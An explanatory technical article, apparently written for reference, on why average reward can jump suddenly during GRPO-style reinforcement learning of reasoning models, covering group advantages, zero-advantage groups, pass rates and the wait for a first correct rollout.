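# Why average reward can jump suddenly when reasoning models are trained by reinforcement learning: problem-by-problem learning curves and zero-advantage groups

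## How reasoning models are trained on checkable answers

A reasoning model is a language model that writes out intermediate work, often thousands of words, before it gives an answer. Developers usually make one by training an existing language model with reinforcement learning. The model attempts problems, a program scores the attempts, and the training procedure adjusts the model's weights to make high-scoring attempts more probable. When the score comes from an automatic check, the method is called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). The reward is usually 1 for a correct answer and 0 for an incorrect one.

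Mroueh (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, lists several kinds of check: comparing the answer with a known solution (which suits mathematics), running generated code against tests, and verifying that the output follows a format. A check of the final answer ignores the reasoning that led to it, so a sound argument with a mistake in the last line gets the same reward of 0 as nonsense.

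Developers track such a run by plotting average reward against training steps. Some curves climb steadily from the start. Others stay almost flat for hundreds of steps and then rise steeply, even though nobody changed the data or settings at that point.

### One training step

Most of the relevant experiments use Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO) or a close variant. *DeepSeekMath* (2024), a paper from the Chinese company DeepSeek, introduced the algorithm. At each training step, the program draws a batch of problems from the dataset, and the current model generates G complete answers, called rollouts, to each problem. The G rollouts for one problem form a group. Generation involves chance, so the same model can solve a problem on one attempt and fail it on the next. The checker gives each rollout a reward. The program compares that reward with the others in the group to compute the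 rollout's advantage, a number that determines how strongly the update makes that rollout more or less likely. The program then updates the weights, and the next step starts from the updated model.

Groups conventionally contain 8 or 16 rollouts, according to *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (Bay and Yearick, 2026), though *DeepSeekMath* used 64. Batch sizes vary more. Each training step for DeepSeek-R1-Zero used 32 problems with 16 rollouts each, or 512 rollouts in all (*DeepSeek-R1*, 2025). *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (Cheng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) used 512 problems per step, also with 16 rollouts each.

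Step counts from different papers are hard to compare because papers define "step" differently. DeepSeek counted every weight update as a step and generated 8,192 rollouts at a time, enough for 16 steps. Cheng and colleagues counted a whole round of sampling, together with the several weight updates that followed, as one step. The number of visits to each problem differs even more. DeepSeek-R1-Zero's 10,400 steps amounted to 1.6 passes through the dataset, so a typical problem came up once or twice in the entire run. Zhu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *What Drives the Zero-to-One Jump?*, trained on the same 1,024 problems at each of ten consecutive steps. An explanation of sudden jumps based on individual problems applies most directly when the same problems keep coming back. If a problem appears only twice, most of any improvement on it has to come from training on other problems.

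### Advantages in a group of eight

For a group with rewards $r_1, \dots, r_G$, GRPO sets the advantage of rollout $i$ to

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \mathrm{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\mathrm{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}.$$

Suppose two of eight rollouts are correct. The mean reward is 2/8 = 0.25. The standard deviation, with the squared deviations averaged over all eight rollouts, is √(0.25 × 0.75) ≈ 0.433. Each correct rollout gets an advantage of (1 − 0.25)/0.433 ≈ +1.73, and each incorrect one gets (0 − 0.25)/0.433 ≈ −0.58. (Software that divides by G − 1 when computing the standard deviation gives +1.62 and −0.54.) The eight advantages add up to zero, so the two large positive advantages balance the six small negative ones.

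A correct rollout gets a larger advantage when fewer rollouts in its group are correct. With one correct rollout in eight, its advantage is +2.65, and the seven failures get −0.38 each. With seven correct in eight, each correct rollout gets +0.38 and the one failure gets −2.65. In Mroueh's notation, a correct rollout has advantage $\sqrt{(1-p)/p}$ and an incorrect one $-\sqrt{p/(1-p)}$, where $p$ is the probability of success.

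Some training recipes skip the division by the standard deviation and use the mean-centred advantage, best known from a variant called Dr. GRPO. In the group with two correct answers, this advantage is +0.75 for each correct answer and −0.25 for each incorrect one. The choice matters for theories of how fast a model improves on a hard problem, but it seems to matter less for overall results. Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025) compared division within each group, division across the whole batch and no division at all in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, and found similar performance.

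Advantages enter the update as weights. Write $\pi_\theta(y \mid x)$ for the probability that a model with weights $\theta$ produces rollout $y$ on problem $x$. Leaving aside some scaling for length, a problem's contribution to the change in $\theta$ points in the direction

$$\sum_{i=1}^{G} A_i \, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_i \mid x).$$

The gradient $\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_i \mid x)$ gives the direction of change in the weights that most increases the probability of rollout $y_i$. Training moves the weights in that direction if the rollout's advantage is positive and in the opposite direction if it is negative. Every token (a word or word fragment) in a rollout has the same advantage, so a correct answer reinforces its detours as well as its useful steps. GRPO also uses clipping to limit how far one batch of rollouts can push the probability of any token. All problems update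 the same weights, so training on one problem can raise or lower the success rate on another.

Many versions of the method add a penalty for drifting away from a reference model, normally the model as it stood at the start. The penalty is a coefficient β times the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence

$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta}\!\left[\log \frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)}\right],$$

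which is zero when the two models assign the same probabilities and grows as they move apart. *DeepSeekMath* set β to 0.04. DeepSeek-R1-Zero's developers used 0.001 and replaced the reference with the latest model every 400 steps, a much looser leash. Khatri and colleagues dropped the penalty altogether, as other large training efforts had done, and so did Zhu and colleagues. Without it, and without any other added term, the advantages alone determine the update.

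### Pass rates and averages

The pass rate $p$ of a problem is the probability that one rollout from the current model solves it. It depends on both the problem and the model, so it changes during training. Pass rates can vary enormously within a single test set. *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (Chen, Tworek and colleagues, 2021) includes three programming problems on which the 12-billion-parameter Codex model had pass rates of 0.9, 0.17 and 0.005.

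Aggregate reward is the average over many problems. With rewards of 0 and 1 its expected value after $t$ steps is simply the mean pass rate,

$$\bar p(t) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N} p_j(t),$$

where $p_j(t)$ is the pass rate of problem $j$ and $N$ the number of problems. Published reward curves do not always show exactly this quantity. DeepSeek-R1-Zero's reward gave equal weight to correctness and to correct formatting, so its total could rise because the model had learned to put its answer between the right tags. Curves computed on training batches also wobble with the luck of the draw. If a model always solved half the problems in a dataset and never solved the other half, the average over a random batch of 48 problems would have a standard deviation of about 7 percentage points with no learning going on at all. Khatri and colleagues avoided the problem by testing on the same 1,000 held-out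 problems every 100 steps.

The average also doesn't show how success is spread over the problems. A mean of 0.3 could come from a model that always solves 30% of the problems and never solves the rest, or from one that solves every problem 30% of the time. These cases can be distinguished by pass@k, the probability that at least one of k rollouts is correct. For a single problem with pass rate $p$, it equals $1-(1-p)^k$; for a test set, it is the average of this value over the problems. In the example, pass@8 is 0.30 for the first model and 0.94 for the second. Codex solved 28.8% of its test problems with one attempt each and 70.2% with a hundred. If its pass rate had been 28.8% on every problem, a hundred attempts at each would have solved practically all of them, so many of the problems must have been far harder for Codex than the average suggests.

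To estimate pass@k, Chen and colleagues generated $n \ge k$ rollouts per problem, counted the $c$ correct ones, and computed $1-\binom{n-c}{k}/\binom{n}{k}$. Substituting the observed success rate $c/n$ for $p$ in $1-(1-p)^k$ is more obvious but gives a biased estimate.

Papers on hard problems often report that pass@128 was zero before training. For a single problem, this doesn't show that the model can never solve it, since a model with a 1% pass rate would fail all 128 attempts more than a quarter of the time. The distinction matters because training can still reinforce a very rare success.

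### Flat stretches, jumps and steady climbs

*RL Grokking Recipe* (Sun, Cao and colleagues, 2025) reports the clearest jumps. The researchers trained a 4-billion-parameter model on families of artificial programming problems. On one family, the model made no progress when it was rewarded only for programs that passed all their tests, so the researchers first rewarded the share of tests passed and later switched to the all-or-nothing reward. After the switch, the share of fully correct programs stayed under 1% for about 450 steps, then rose to nearly 100%. Another run, on programs that simulate bouncing balls, used the all-or-nothing reward throughout. The reward stayed near zero until about step 200, then jumped to 0.7. The researchers call this grokking, a term from supervised learning for when a network memorises its training examples and only much later begins to succeed on new ones. The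 curves have a similar shape, but that doesn't show that they have the same cause.

Khatri and colleagues saw something quite different with a batch of the same size, 48 problems with 16 rollouts each. They trained an 8-billion-parameter model on mathematics for 100,000 GPU-hours, about 7,400 steps. A smooth curve fitted to the first half of the run predicted the second half closely. Their formula for the share of the eventual gain achieved after an amount of computation $C$ is

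$$\frac{1}{1+(C_{\mathrm{mid}}/C)^{B}},$$

where $C_{\mathrm{mid}}$ marks the halfway point and $B$ sets the steepness. Drawn against the logarithm of $C$ this is an S-shape, slow at first, which might look like a mild version of the same plateau. But for $B$ of 1 or less, the curve drawn against $C$ itself has no flat start whatever. There is a caveat on the other side too: the fits leave out roughly the first 1,500 GPU-hours, so they are not much help with the opening of a run, where one would look for a plateau.

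Developers now also aim for steady progress. Microsoft AI (2026) reports training its model MAI-Thinking-1 with a system built for "sustained log-linear climbs over many thousands of steps". The same type of task can produce either steady progress or long plateaus. Huang, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *On the Emergence of Implicit Curriculum in RLVR Learning Dynamics*, trained models to multiply whole numbers and got both, depending on which lengths of number they put in the training set.

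Some jumps and plateaus in reward curves are separate from this puzzle. DeepSeek-R1-Zero's performance jumped at step 8,200 because its developers had just doubled the maximum length of a rollout, from 32,768 to 65,536 tokens. A plateau that follows improvement also raises different questions from one that precedes it. *What Broke & Why* (2026) describes a question-answering agent, rewarded only for correct final answers, whose score rose cleanly and then levelled off around step 2,000, below that of a smaller published agent.

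### An explanation in three steps

One explanation for the jumps starts with how the model learns from a single problem. If all the rollouts in a group have the same reward, each reward equals the mean and every advantage is zero. Such a zero-advantage group contributes nothing to the part of the update that depends on rewards. For a problem with a pass rate of 0.5%, about 96% of groups of eight rollouts contain no correct answer, so the problem can come up many times without affecting that part of the update.

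Chance may eventually produce a mixed group, with at least one correct and one incorrect rollout. The update then makes the correct answer more likely. More correct answers lead to more mixed groups, which raise the pass rate further until nearly every rollout succeeds and little is left to correct. On this account, the pass rate follows an S-shaped curve with a long flat beginning. The change from rarely solved to reliably solved is the problem's flip, and its flip time is the step at which the pass rate crosses one half. Zhu and colleagues describe this pattern on hard mathematics problems, which stay unsolved for many steps and then make a "zero-to-one" jump. They date the change by the first test in which any rollout succeeds, which can come well before the flip.

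The aggregate reward is the mean of the pass rates on individual problems, so the shape of its curve depends on when each problem flips from mostly failed to mostly solved. If a thousand problems flip at widely scattered times, the average climbs gradually, however abrupt each flip is. The average jumps only if many problems flip at nearly the same time, and the explanation of how a single problem flips doesn't explain why many would flip together.

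Researchers can test each of these steps separately, and any one could be wrong even if the others are right. The claim about zero-advantage groups follows from the formula for the advantage, and a training program can log how often such groups occur. Testing the claim about S-shaped curves requires measuring the pass rates of individual problems throughout a run. A problem's pass rate might instead rise gradually because of updates from other problems, even without a correct rollout on that problem. The addition is true whatever the curves look like, but measurements could show that flips don't account for the rise in the average, since a modest improvement on every problem at once would produce the same total.

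## Why a group with identical rewards gives no gradient

A lone correct rollout in a group of eight has a large advantage, +2.65, but it is only one of the eight rollouts that contribute to the update. How strongly the whole group changes the weights depends on the sum of the eight contributions, which has a simple form when rewards are 0 or 1.

### The group-standard-deviation identity

The score vector of rollout $i$, $s_i = \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_i \mid x)$, is the direction in weight space that most increases that rollout's probability. If $k$ of the $G$ rollouts are correct, with $0 < k < G$, the mean reward is $k/G$ and the standard deviation is $\sigma = \sqrt{k(G-k)}/G$. Each correct rollout has advantage $(G-k)/(G\sigma)$, and each incorrect one has $-k/(G\sigma)$.

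Let $\bar s_+$ be the average score vector of the correct rollouts and $\bar s_-$ that of the incorrect ones. The correct score vectors add up to $k\bar s_+$ and the incorrect ones to $(G-k)\bar s_-$, so the group's average contribution to the update is

$$g = \frac{1}{G}\sum_{i=1}^{G} A_i s_i = \frac{k(G-k)}{G^2\sigma}\,\bar s_+ \;-\; \frac{(G-k)k}{G^2\sigma}\,\bar s_-.$$

Both fractions equal $\sigma$, because $k(G-k)/G^2 = \sigma^2$. The contribution is therefore

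$$g = \sigma\,(\bar s_+ - \bar s_-).$$

Bay and Yearick call this the group-standard-deviation identity. The difference $\bar s_+ - \bar s_-$ gives the direction of the gradient, away from the incorrect rollouts and towards the correct ones, and $\sigma$ scales it. In a group of eight, $\sigma$ is 0.33 with one correct answer, 0.43 with two, 0.48 with three and 0.50 with four, then falls symmetrically. A single correct answer therefore gives a multiplier two thirds the size of that for an even split, even though its own advantage is large. With mean-centred advantages, the multiplier is $\sigma^2$, rising from 0.11 for one correct answer to 0.25 for four.

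At $k=0$ or $k=G$ one of the two averages doesn't exist, and the formula for the advantage becomes 0/0. In practice the software either adds a small constant to the denominator or sets the advantages to zero, and either way the group contributes nothing to the gradient. A group of eight failures has the same effect as a group of eight successes, because subtracting the mean removes whatever the rewards have in common. *DAPO* (2025), which describes a training system from ByteDance and Tsinghua University, uses rewards of +1 and −1, but this relabelling doesn't change the advantages.

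For mixed groups, the identity is exact only at the first update after sampling, and only without GRPO's length scaling. Once the weights have changed, clipping and the new probabilities alter how much each rollout counts. A group with identical rewards still gives no gradient, because all these corrections multiply an advantage of zero.

### How often all the rewards agree

If the rollouts for a problem are independent draws, each correct with probability $p$, the chance that all $G$ are correct is $p^G$ and the chance that all are incorrect is $(1-p)^G$. The probability of a zero-advantage group is therefore

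$$p^G + (1-p)^G.$$

| Pass rate $p$ | $G=8$ | $G=16$ | $G=64$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.8% | 0.003% | practically 0 |
| 0.1 | 43% | 19% | 0.1% |
| 0.05 | 66% | 44% | 4% |
| 0.01 | 92% | 85% | 53% |
| 0.001 | 99% | 98% | 94% |

The formula is symmetric, so a problem with a 95% pass rate produces zero-advantage groups as often as one with a 5% pass rate. Increasing the group size makes these groups much less common at a pass rate of 5%, but only slightly less common at 0.1%. At exactly 0% or 100%, every group has zero advantage regardless of its size.

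However, some problems that appear to have a success rate of exactly 0 do get solved occasionally. In *Unlearnable, or Unmeasured?*, Chakma, Sakib and colleagues (2026) trained a model with half a billion parameters five times on 1,023 competition problems, using groups of eight rollouts. Following a rule from earlier work, they set aside 218 problems because they had earned no reward in training. When they later sampled 128 rollouts for each of these problems, 116 of the 218 had at least one correct rollout.

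### A rare signal is still a signal

The gradient computed from one sampled group can be zero even when the gradient of the pass rate is not. A problem with a pass rate of 1% has a nonzero pass-rate gradient, but in most groups of eight, every answer is wrong and the group's gradient is zero. Descriptions of zero-advantage groups often conflate the two gradients, even when they are reasonable as practical advice on choosing training data. For example, *What Broke & Why* says that "when groups stop disagreeing, learning has stopped", and *Thompson-Sampled Curriculum for GRPO* (2026) describes moving computation "to the prompts where a gradient exists".

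The average over all possible groups makes this precise. Let $m_+$ be the expected score vector of a correct rollout and $m_-$ that of an incorrect one. The probabilities of all rollouts add up to 1 whatever the weights are, so the expected score vector over all rollouts is zero, which gives $p\,m_+ + (1-p)\,m_- = 0$. The gradient of the pass rate is the expected value of reward times score vector, or $p\,m_+$. Putting these together,

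$$\nabla_\theta\, p = p(1-p)\,(m_+ - m_-).$$

Now take the mean-centred update, $\sigma^2(\bar s_+ - \bar s_-)$. For any given number of correct rollouts in a mixed group, the expected value of $\bar s_+ - \bar s_-$ is $m_+ - m_-$. Averaging $\sigma^2 = k(G-k)/G^2$ over the binomial distribution of $k$ gives $(1-1/G)\,p(1-p)$. So

$$\mathbb{E}[\text{mean-centred update}] = \left(1-\tfrac{1}{G}\right)\nabla_\theta\, p.$$

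This average already includes the groups that contribute nothing. The factor $1-1/G$ is 0.875 for groups of eight, whether the problem is easy or one the model almost never solves. The factor appears because the mean subtracted from each rollout's reward includes that reward. Sakib (2026), in *Luck Is Not Skill*, proves the same result and shows that the factor disappears if the program compares each rollout only with the other $G-1$ rollouts in its group. Raising the learning rate slightly has the same effect as removing the factor.

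When a problem has a pass rate of 1% and groups contain eight answers, about 92% of the groups contribute nothing. The other 8% contribute an average of 0.112 times the contrast $m_+ - m_-$, so the average over all groups is 0.0087 times the contrast. With groups so large that zero-advantage groups almost never occurred, the average update would be 0.0099 times the contrast, only a seventh more. For a problem with a pass rate of 50% and groups of eight, the corresponding coefficient is 0.219, about 25 times that of the hard problem, and nearly all of that difference comes from $p(1-p)$. The expected update on a hard problem is small because the gradient of its pass rate is small. Making correct answers 10% more likely raises the pass rate by five percentage points when the model succeeds half the time, but by only a tenth of a point when it succeeds once in a hundred.

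Zero-advantage groups make the signal rare and noisy. If we hold the contrast fixed and consider only the randomness in how many rollouts succeed, the standard deviation of the update is about 3.5 times its mean at $p = 0.01$ and about a fifth of its mean at $p = 0.5$. How much this matters depends on the batch. If every step included 512 problems with a 1% pass rate, about 40 would give mixed groups, so the model would get a fairly steady signal about what those problems have in common. A single problem that comes up once every few steps usually gives no gradient, and occasionally a sizeable one.

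Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026) prove in *Your Group-Relative Advantage Is Biased* that correct answers to hard problems get too small an advantage in mixed groups. With a pass rate of 1%, for example, a correct rollout should get a mean-centred advantage of 0.99, but the only success in a group of eight gets 0.875. In all-wrong groups, each failure should get −0.01 but gets 0. The theorem is consistent with the argument above because these errors cancel when averaged over every group, as Yang and colleagues point out. The bias matters in practice when a program discards zero-advantage groups and replaces them with other problems, because this changes how much weight each problem receives.

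### What dividing by the standard deviation changes

GRPO divides by the group's reward standard deviation $\sigma$, so the multiplier is $\sigma$ rather than $\sigma^2$. By the same argument as before, the expected update on a problem is $\mathbb{E}[\sigma]\,(m_+ - m_-)$, taking $\sigma$ as zero when all the rewards agree. For a single problem, this points in the same direction as the gradient of the pass rate. Its length differs by an amount that depends on $p$, so the division changes the relative weight of each problem in the total update.

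In a very large group, $\sigma$ approaches $\sqrt{p(1-p)}$. The expected update becomes

$$\frac{\nabla_\theta\, p}{\sqrt{p(1-p)}} = \nabla_\theta\; 2\arcsin\sqrt{p}.$$

Training then maximises $2\arcsin\sqrt p$ instead of the pass rate. The extra weight is 2 at a pass rate of 50%, 4.6 at 5% and 10 at 1%. This change of objective is what people mean when they call the normalised estimator biased. *REINFORCE++* (2025) proves the bias for normally distributed rewards, and Sakib notes that the $1-1/G$ result doesn't carry over to the normalised estimator.

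Real groups are far from the limit. With $G=8$, the average multipliers of $m_+ - m_-$ are as follows.

| Pass rate | Share of groups that are mixed | Mean-centred | Divided by σ | Divided by σ, very large group | Share of large-group value reached |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 99% | 0.219 | 0.464 | 0.500 | 93% |
| 0.05 | 34% | 0.042 | 0.117 | 0.218 | 54% |
| 0.01 | 8% | 0.0087 | 0.026 | 0.099 | 26% |

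Here zero-advantage groups are accompanied by a loss in the expected gradient, and the loss is worst on the hardest problems. At a pass rate of 5%, the mixed groups have an average multiplier of 0.35, compared with the large-group value of 0.218, but only a third of the groups are mixed, and their higher multiplier doesn't make up for the groups that give no gradient. (With mean-centred advantages it does, apart from the constant loss of one eighth.) Bay and Yearick calculate that a problem with a 5% pass rate needs groups of 69 to reach 95% of the large-group gradient, while one with a 50% pass rate needs groups of 11.

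Losing the gradient from groups with identical rewards also limits how much GRPO can favour hard problems. For a very small pass rate, nearly every mixed group has exactly one correct answer, and the expected multiplier is close to $\sqrt{G-1}\,p$. Like the mean-centred multiplier, this is proportional to $p$. With groups of eight, dividing by $\sigma$ enlarges the update by at most a factor of about 3, compared with 2.1 at a pass rate of 50%. The tenfold weight at a 1% pass rate applies only in the large-group limit, which no actual training run reaches. Bay and Yearick examined the share of the total gradient that goes to problems with pass rates below 0.1 or above 0.9 in Big-Math, a collection of mathematics problems. Division raises that share from 13.9% to 24.7% in the large-group limit, but only from 14.3% to 17.0% in their simulated run with groups of eight.

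Expected values don't determine how a short run will go. In *Gradient Starvation in Binary-Reward GRPO*, Nie, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained a 9-billion-parameter model from Alibaba's open Qwen family on GSM8K, a set of grade-school math word problems. In a logged run with groups of four, each step had only four groups, and 69% of the groups had zero advantage. If the groups were independent, all four had zero advantage in nearly a quarter of the steps, which left those steps with no reward signal. After 200 steps, accuracy with groups of four had risen from 25.5% to 28.4%, averaged over seven runs. With groups of eight, it reached 81.7%.

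Nie and colleagues conclude that the number of groups with any signal matters more than the expected size of the update. They cite another advantage rule, which gives groups with identical rewards a small nonzero advantage and produced more learning than GRPO's rule despite a smaller expected update. The result fits the point about noise, but it isn't a clean test, because the larger groups also meant twice as many rollouts per problem and, on hard problems, they raise the expected GRPO update by about half. Early gains compound, so a difference of that size in average speed could produce a wide gap by step 200.

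### Measured rates

The average pass rate is a poor guide to how many groups will have zero advantage. The function $p^G + (1-p)^G$ is convex, high at both ends and low in the middle, so a dataset with a wide spread of difficulty produces more such groups than one in which every problem has the average pass rate. Xin (2026), in *Are Verifier Errors Independent Within a GRPO Group?*, sampled 24,998 groups of eight from a small Qwen model on three mathematics datasets. The mean reward was about 0.26, for which the formula gives 9% zero-advantage groups, but the actual share was 65%. Xin also found that the checker's mistakes cluster within groups, but cautions that differences in difficulty would produce such a gap even with a perfect checker.

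Nie and colleagues report a similar gap for groups of two, 90% against 56%. Their 90% is probably too high. It follows from pass rates of exactly 0 for 57.5% of the problems and exactly 1 for 22.5%, and the published averages match only if the remaining 20% have an average pass rate of one half. Estimating each pass rate from two rollouts would produce these figures, but such coarse estimates wrongly put many problems at 0 or 1.

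Big-Math gives much better estimates because it includes 64 rollouts from Meta's Llama-3.1-8B for each of 215,608 problems. Applying the formula to these pass rates, Bay and Yearick find that 44% of groups of eight would have zero advantage. The share is 59% for groups of four, 32% for sixteen and 17% for sixty-four. Drawing groups of eight directly from the recorded rollouts gives 43%, so assuming independent draws makes little difference here. Bay and Yearick also say that no group size would help with 11.2% of the problems, because the model got all 64 rollouts wrong (4.0%) or all right (7.2%). The data don't establish this, since a model with a 1% pass rate on a problem would often fail 64 times in a row.

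All these figures except Nie and colleagues' 69% describe models that weren't being trained at the time. During training the share changes, rising in some runs and falling in others. In *EP-GRPO*, Yu, Li and colleagues (2026) ran GRPO on the MATH dataset of competition problems with groups of eight, and logged zero-advantage groups at 58.8% of 16,882 steps. The rate rose from 53.6% early in training to 61.0% in the middle and 61.8% late. In *AAPO*, Xiong, Zhou and colleagues (2025) saw the share come close to 100% more and more often as training went on. But in *Selective Rollout* (2026), the share drifted slowly down for an agent learning household tasks in ALFWorld, a text-based simulator. It averaged 42% and swung between 10% and 90% from one iteration to the next.

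These trends are compatible because a problem that goes from never solved to always solved gives zero-advantage groups at first, then mostly mixed groups, then zero-advantage groups again. The share of zero-advantage groups across the whole dataset depends on how many problems are at the middle stage at the time. The household agent began with mostly failures, and the share fell as some of its all-wrong groups became mixed. If a model starts with many problems that it solves about half the time, the share will rise as it learns to solve them consistently.

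The make-up of the zero-advantage groups is more informative than their number. *DAPO* reports that the share of problems with every rollout correct kept growing during training. Bay and Yearick later compared that curve with the average of $p^{32}$ over a distribution of pass rates moving towards mastery. The average fits reasonably well ($R^2 = 0.92$), but an ordinary saturating curve fits better (0.98), so the match is weak confirmation. *Train at Moving Edge* (2026) likewise reports that easy problems with all answers correct took up a large part of the sampling as the model improved.

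Gupta's *Where RLOO Stops on Countdown* gives the clearest breakdown. In Countdown, the player combines three or four given numbers by arithmetic to reach a target. Gupta trained a half-billion-parameter Qwen model on this puzzle for 100 steps, with groups of eight and without dividing advantages by $\sigma$. The reward was 1 for a correct answer, 0.1 for a readable but wrong one and 0 for anything else. The share of zero-advantage groups stayed near 28% throughout, which hid a change in their makeup. At the first step, 27% of all groups consisted of eight readable but wrong answers, while at the last step 24% consisted of eight correct ones. Mean reward rose from 0.31 to 0.56 over the run.

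So a developer who logs only the combined total of all-correct and all-wrong groups can easily misread it. A rising share of all-correct groups is mostly a by-product of success, but it makes each update smaller and dependent on fewer problems, because the program averages the gradient over the whole batch, including groups that contribute nothing. *DAPO* gives this as the reason for replacing such groups. The all-wrong groups are the ones relevant to plateaus, since they come from problems the model has not yet learned.

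### What can still change the model's answers

Zero advantage removes only the part of the update that depends on rewards. If a run includes a KL penalty, that term still acts on the rollouts of a zero-advantage group, as Xin and Yu and colleagues both note. *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) used 512 rollouts per problem to pick out MATH problems with uniform rewards, and reports that the advantages vanished and the KL term dominated the update. This term can only pull the model back towards the reference model, and its gradient is zero when the two are identical, as at the start of most runs. It does not depend on which answers are correct, and it may undo progress that the model has made elsewhere. The runs for *DAPO* had no KL penalty.

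An entropy bonus, which rewards the model for keeping its choices of words varied, also affects training regardless of the rewards for its answers. Gupta's run had a small one. More variety might produce a correct answer to a problem the model keeps failing in the same way, or it might spoil a long calculation. Momentum also keeps the weights moving for a while after a batch without any signal, because an optimiser such as AdamW, which *DAPO* used, carries part of the earlier gradients into later steps.

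Additional rewards can give unequal rewards to a group of wrong answers. Suppose seven of eight wrong answers are unreadable and earn 0, while the eighth is readable and earns 0.1. Under standard GRPO, the readable answer gets an advantage of +2.65, the same as a lone correct answer would get, because dividing by the standard deviation cancels the size of the difference. With mean-centred advantages, its advantage is a tenth of what a lone correct answer would get. Either way, the model learns to write readable answers, which may or may not bring it closer to correct ones. Length penalties can also break ties. *DAPO* has one, but its filter checks only correctness, so it discards an all-wrong group even when the lengths differ.

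Checker errors have a similar effect on problems the model has mastered. If a checker independently rejects each correct answer 5% of the time, then by Sakib's calculation 34% of all-correct groups of eight will look mixed. When it rejects one answer out of eight, that answer gets an advantage of about −2.5 even though it is correct. With mean-centred advantages, these false signals average to zero over many groups, but they still add noise.

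The largest influence is probably training on other problems, since every problem shares the same weights. *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* tests this directly by training a separate copy of the model on each of thirty problems (ten easy, ten medium and ten hard) and measuring each copy's accuracy on a standard set of test problems. Training on a single easy or medium problem usually preserved or improved accuracy on the test problems. Training on a single hard problem sometimes helped but often did serious damage, in some cases leaving the model worse than before training. The researchers attribute part of the damage to updates that reinforced lucky successes, such as a geometry answer of 40 with no reasoning behind it.

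A problem's pass rate can therefore rise or fall even when all its own groups have zero advantage. The experiment doesn't show how much it can change this way for a problem the model never solves. On the hardest test problems, which the starting model had failed in all eight attempts, accuracy stayed at zero in all thirty runs. But each run trained on only one problem, whereas an ordinary run trains on thousands, so this result may not hold there.

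## From a first correct answer to a reliably solved problem

Suppose for now that a model almost never solves a particular problem and that training on other problems doesn't affect how often it succeeds. The model has to produce a correct answer by chance before the reward can change anything. After that, the updates have to make correct answers common. Both stages can be slow, for different reasons.

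### Waiting for a success

Whenever the problem comes up, the model makes $G$ attempts, and the chance that at least one is correct is $1-(1-p)^G$. While every attempt fails, the group has zero advantage and $p$ stays where it is. The average number of visits up to the first success is therefore

$$\frac{1}{1-(1-p)^G}.$$

With a pass rate of 0.1% and groups of 16, each visit to the problem has a 1.6% chance of producing a success, and the first success takes about 63 visits on average. Ten passes through the dataset give a 15% chance of any success.

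| Pass rate | Average visits to first success ($G=16$) | Chance of a success in ten visits |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1.8 | over 99.9% |
| 1% | 6.7 | 80% |
| 0.1% | 63 | 15% |
| 0.01% | 625 | 1.6% |

Larger groups reduce the number of visits a problem needs before its first success, but not the number of rollouts. At a pass rate of 0.1%, the first success takes about 1,000 rollouts on average, whether they come in 63 groups of 16 or 16 groups of 64. In a run like DeepSeek-R1-Zero's, where a typical problem came up once or twice, training would usually end before a problem this hard produced a correct answer to reinforce.

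The wait also varies widely. At a pass rate of 0.1%, about one problem in ten has its first success within seven visits, and another one in ten takes more than 143. Past failures don't shorten the remaining wait, so after a hundred visits without a success, the expected wait is still 63 more. Two equally hard problems can therefore start to improve at very different times.

*What Outcome RL Buys* (2026) describes this bottleneck in a language model. The starting model solved only 24% of a set of hard training problems with 64 attempts at each. Success rates rose on problems where the model had sampled a correct answer during training, but did not change on the other hard problems.

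### How much one success changes

If only one of $G$ rollouts is correct, that rollout's advantage is $\sqrt{G-1}$, or 3.87 in a group of 16. The multiplier on the whole group's update is $\sqrt{G-1}/G$, or 0.24, about half the maximum of 0.5. These numbers depend only on how many rollouts were correct. Wang, Basu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Spurious Advantage Hidden in GRPO* that a lucky guess therefore gets the same advantage as a sound derivation.

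They split the pass rate into two sources. If the model reaches the answer by reasoning with probability $p_r$, and otherwise hits on it some other way with probability $p_g$, then

$$p = p_r + (1-p_r)\,p_g.$$

On a multiple-choice question with four options, random guessing alone produces an average of four correct answers in a group of 16. Mathematics problems are less open to guessing, but not immune. Wang and colleagues sorted 7,399 problems from the MATH dataset by the form of their answers, and found that 56% had answers from a limited set. For 24% of the problems the answer was a whole number between −10 and 10, which a uniform guess in that range would match 4.8% of the time. At that rate, more than half of all groups of 16 would contain a lucky success. (A model's guesses are not uniform, so the actual rate could be higher or lower.)

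Guessing shortens the wait for a first correct answer, but that answer may not come from a usable method. The pass rate can still rise afterwards, because the model can memorize the answer if the problem keeps coming back. The reward curve would then look the same as if the model had learned to solve the problem.

To reduce the influence of guesses, Wang and colleagues gave every correct rollout the same advantage, regardless of how the rest of its group did, and scaled the negative advantages so that the total was still zero. They trained a half-billion-parameter Qwen model. Its average accuracy on four benchmarks with limited answer sets was 43.1%, compared with 38.5% for GRPO, while the two methods performed about equally on four open-answer benchmarks. This pattern fits their explanation, but their rule also makes a group's update proportional to its number of correct answers, which shifts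 weight from hard problems to easy ones. The gain may therefore not come from reducing the influence of lucky guesses.

When only one rollout in a group is correct, the update is noisy even if that rollout is well reasoned, because it reinforces the rollout's incidental features along with its reasoning. When several are correct, their incidental features partly cancel and what they have in common remains. *Learning Robust Reasoning through Guided Adversarial Self-Play* (2026) proves that the signal-to-noise ratio of a GRPO update increases with the number of correct rollouts in the group.

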